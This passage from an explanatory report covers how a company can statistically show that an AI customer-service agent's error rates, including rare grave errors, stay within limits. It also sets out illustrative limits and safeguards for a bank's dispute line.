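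Grading errors also narrow the measured gap. Yu and colleagues estimated the error rates of the CXBench judge by comparing its grades with a software engineer's. If a judge had those error rates for both human and AI agents, a true gap of 2.5 points would appear as about 1.9, just inside the 2-point margin.

Small increases in the error rate can also add up over several tests. If each new version of the AI agent only has to be within 2 points of the one before it, error rates could rise from 10 percent to 12, then 14, then 16, with every version passing. Schumi and Wittes call this "biocreep" in drug trials. An older AI agent can still be a useful reference, but the company should also compare each new version with the original human baseline.

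### Showing that a grave error is rare

A sample of 3,500 contacts is far too small to measure how often grave errors occur. In the harm example, the AI agent made 60 grave errors per 100,000 contacts. At that rate, a sample of 3,500 would contain about two on average and would have a 12 percent chance of containing none.

The rule of three gives a limit for an error that never appears in a test. If n independent contacts contain no such error, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The rule comes from finding the rate p at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

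(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a company therefore needs 30,000 contacts without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 contacts in total to support the same claim. Even an AI agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would get through 30,000 contacts without a failure only 22 percent of the time.

The rule also applies to smaller groups of customers, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If 1,500 of the 30,000 calls were in Spanish, finding no failures shows only that the failure rate for those callers is below 1 in 500.

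Finding no failures means little if nobody looked for them properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical researchers to ask how thoroughly a trial searched for harm before they rely on a finding of no harm. For a contact centre, a thorough search means checking the contacts themselves rather than waiting for complaints.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If a failure had been occurring in 1 percent of cases, 520 clean tests are strong evidence that the AI system has improved. If the question is whether the failure occurs once in 10,000 cases or half as often, 520 clean tests are very weak evidence, and a single failure would be about 26 times stronger.

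Kaur's analysis also suggests a method that needs fewer calls, which is to run tests that a safe system and an unsafe one would handle differently. If 1 percent of a bank's callers are impostors, most of the 30,000 ordinary calls don't test how the system handles impostors. The bank could place 300 impostor calls instead. If none succeeds, fewer than 1 percent of impostor calls should get through, which is fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all calls. This works only if the bank has a good estimate of how many callers are impostors and its testers are as skilled as real criminals.

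Developers with access to a model's internal scores may also be able to estimate the rate of a rare failure indirectly. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes reversing the effect of the model's later training to make the failure more common, measuring its rate in the altered model, and using that to estimate the much lower rate in the original. A company that rents its model from another firm may not have the access this requires.

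### What correlated errors do to both tests

These sample sizes assume that errors are independent. To allow for each worker's habits, statisticians multiply the sample by the same factor that widened the spread of errors in the example of 500 workers:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of contacts from each worker. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* shows how quickly this factor grows. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is 1.09 for 10 contacts each, about 2 for 100 and about 11 for 1,000. The company in the earlier example could grade 10 contacts from each of about 380 workers, or 100 from each of 70, which is nearly twice as much grading.

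An AI agent's errors cluster on particular requests, so repeating a task shows how consistent the agent is but little about how it would do on other tasks. *Stateful CARS* (2026) used 15 τ-bench tasks to test whether a method for keeping AI agents within policy made them less successful, with a non-inferiority margin of 10 points. Its 90 pairs of runs came from running each of the 15 tasks six times. The results could not establish non-inferiority, and the paper estimates that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

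Repeating scenarios weakens the rule of three even more. Suppose a company gets 30,000 contacts without a failure by running 300 scenarios 100 times each. If the AI agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at a given scenario, the test provides little more evidence than 300 separate contacts would. It can then show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000.

Testing on randomly chosen real contacts largely avoids this problem. If a fault affects one request in 50, it will affect about one in 50 of the sample, so the measured rate includes it. But the result applies only to the version of the AI agent, the policy and the mix of requests that were tested. A new version can change the answer to thousands of requests at once, so the company has to test again after each important change. A company that changes its agent every week may never finish checking 30,000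 contacts handled by the same version. It is often easier to make a grave error impossible than to prove that it is rare.

### Limits that others have published

Some organisations already publish limits for scripted work. The International Academy of Emergency Medical Dispatch (2026) accredits centres that use its scripted emergency questions. Jeff Clawson, who invented the question cards used in Salt Lake City, is on its board of trustees. Its standards allow 7 percent of reviewed calls to be non-compliant. They also set a limit of 3 percent for each of four kinds of departure from the script: critical, major, moderate and minor. Separate limits are a good idea, but it is odd to allow as many critical departures as minor ones. Only one in 13 centres holds the accreditation, according to the academy's *The ACE Approach*.

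The *Quality Call Monitoring Tool*, an older set of rules for Medicare's phone lines for doctors, required a pass rate of at least 90 percent on privacy. It therefore allowed a failure rate of up to 10 percent on a legal duty, so publication alone is not a good reason to copy a limit.

The closest thing to a published limit for AI agents comes from COPC, a company that sets standards for contact centres. COPC's *Key Updates at a glance* summarises the latest version of its standard, which applies the same performance requirements to people and technology. A person or system that makes frequent errors must stop handling contacts until someone fixes the cause. The summary does not define "frequent", so a contact centre would have to look for a number in the full standard or choose its own.

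None of these documents sets a numerical limit for each kind of failure by an AI agent.

### A bank's dispute line

A bank that wants such limits for its dispute line could start with a table like this one. The numbers are illustrative.

| Failure kind | Type of limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong general answer, such as how long an investigation takes | Human baseline and a ceiling | At most 2 points worse than workers, and never above 10 percent |
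| Promise of a refund that the bank may not pay | Fixed limit | Below 1 in 1,000 contacts |
| False statement that leads a customer to drop a valid dispute | Fixed limit | Below 1 in 10,000 contacts |
| Account opened to an impostor | Technical block and a fixed limit | No access before an identity check, and no success in 300 impostor calls |
| Missing notice about written confirmation | Technical block | Software gives the notice before the dispute can go ahead |
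| Dispute filed with details the customer did not approve | Technical block | Software files only the details that the customer confirmed |
| Valid dispute refused | A person's approval | A service worker decides every refusal |

A human baseline works for general answers because errors in them are common enough to count and usually cheap to correct. The ceiling on errors prevents the bank from passing a bad AI agent by comparing it with badly trained staff.

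The next two failures need fixed limits because the bank can't easily block them. An AI agent can phrase a false promise in so many ways that software searching for certain words will miss some. The bank would have to grade a large sample of conversations, using a language model whose grading people have checked. The limit on dropped valid disputes is stricter than the limit on false promises, because a broken promise at least gives the customer a reason to call back.

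Tolerating any missing notices makes little sense. The notice Regulation E requires can have the same wording every time, so the bank can have its software display it in a chat or play it on a call rather than rely on the AI agent to give it.

Software can also compare the dispute with the details the customer confirmed and block the filing if they differ, as CXBench's does. This won't catch the error if the customer confirmed the wrong payment by mistake. Similarly, an identity check won't stop an impostor who knows the right answers, so the table also includes test calls.

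A person needs to review refusals because they depend on judgement and a mistake can cost the customer the whole disputed amount. The cost of review is manageable if refusals are uncommon. Suppose the line gets 100,000 contacts a month, 5 percent end in a proposed refusal and each refusal takes five minutes to review. That comes to about 417 hours a month, or roughly three full-time workers. Reviewers should see the original records as well as the AI agent's summary, which may be wrong, as when GPT-5 described a regular airline customer as a Gold member. The bank should also add some refusals it knows to be wrong to the queue, to check that reviewers don't approve everything.

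The blocks and fixed limits should apply to service workers as well, since an impostor does the same damage whoever opens the account.

Finally, the bank has to decide what happens when the AI agent breaks a limit. With 100,000 contacts a month, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow about 10 grave errors a month, but the bank should act after the first. It should search its logs for other errors with the same cause, contact the affected customers and stop the AI agent from handling that type of request until someone has fixed the fault. Those requests then go to service workers, so the bank needs to keep enough trained staff to take them.
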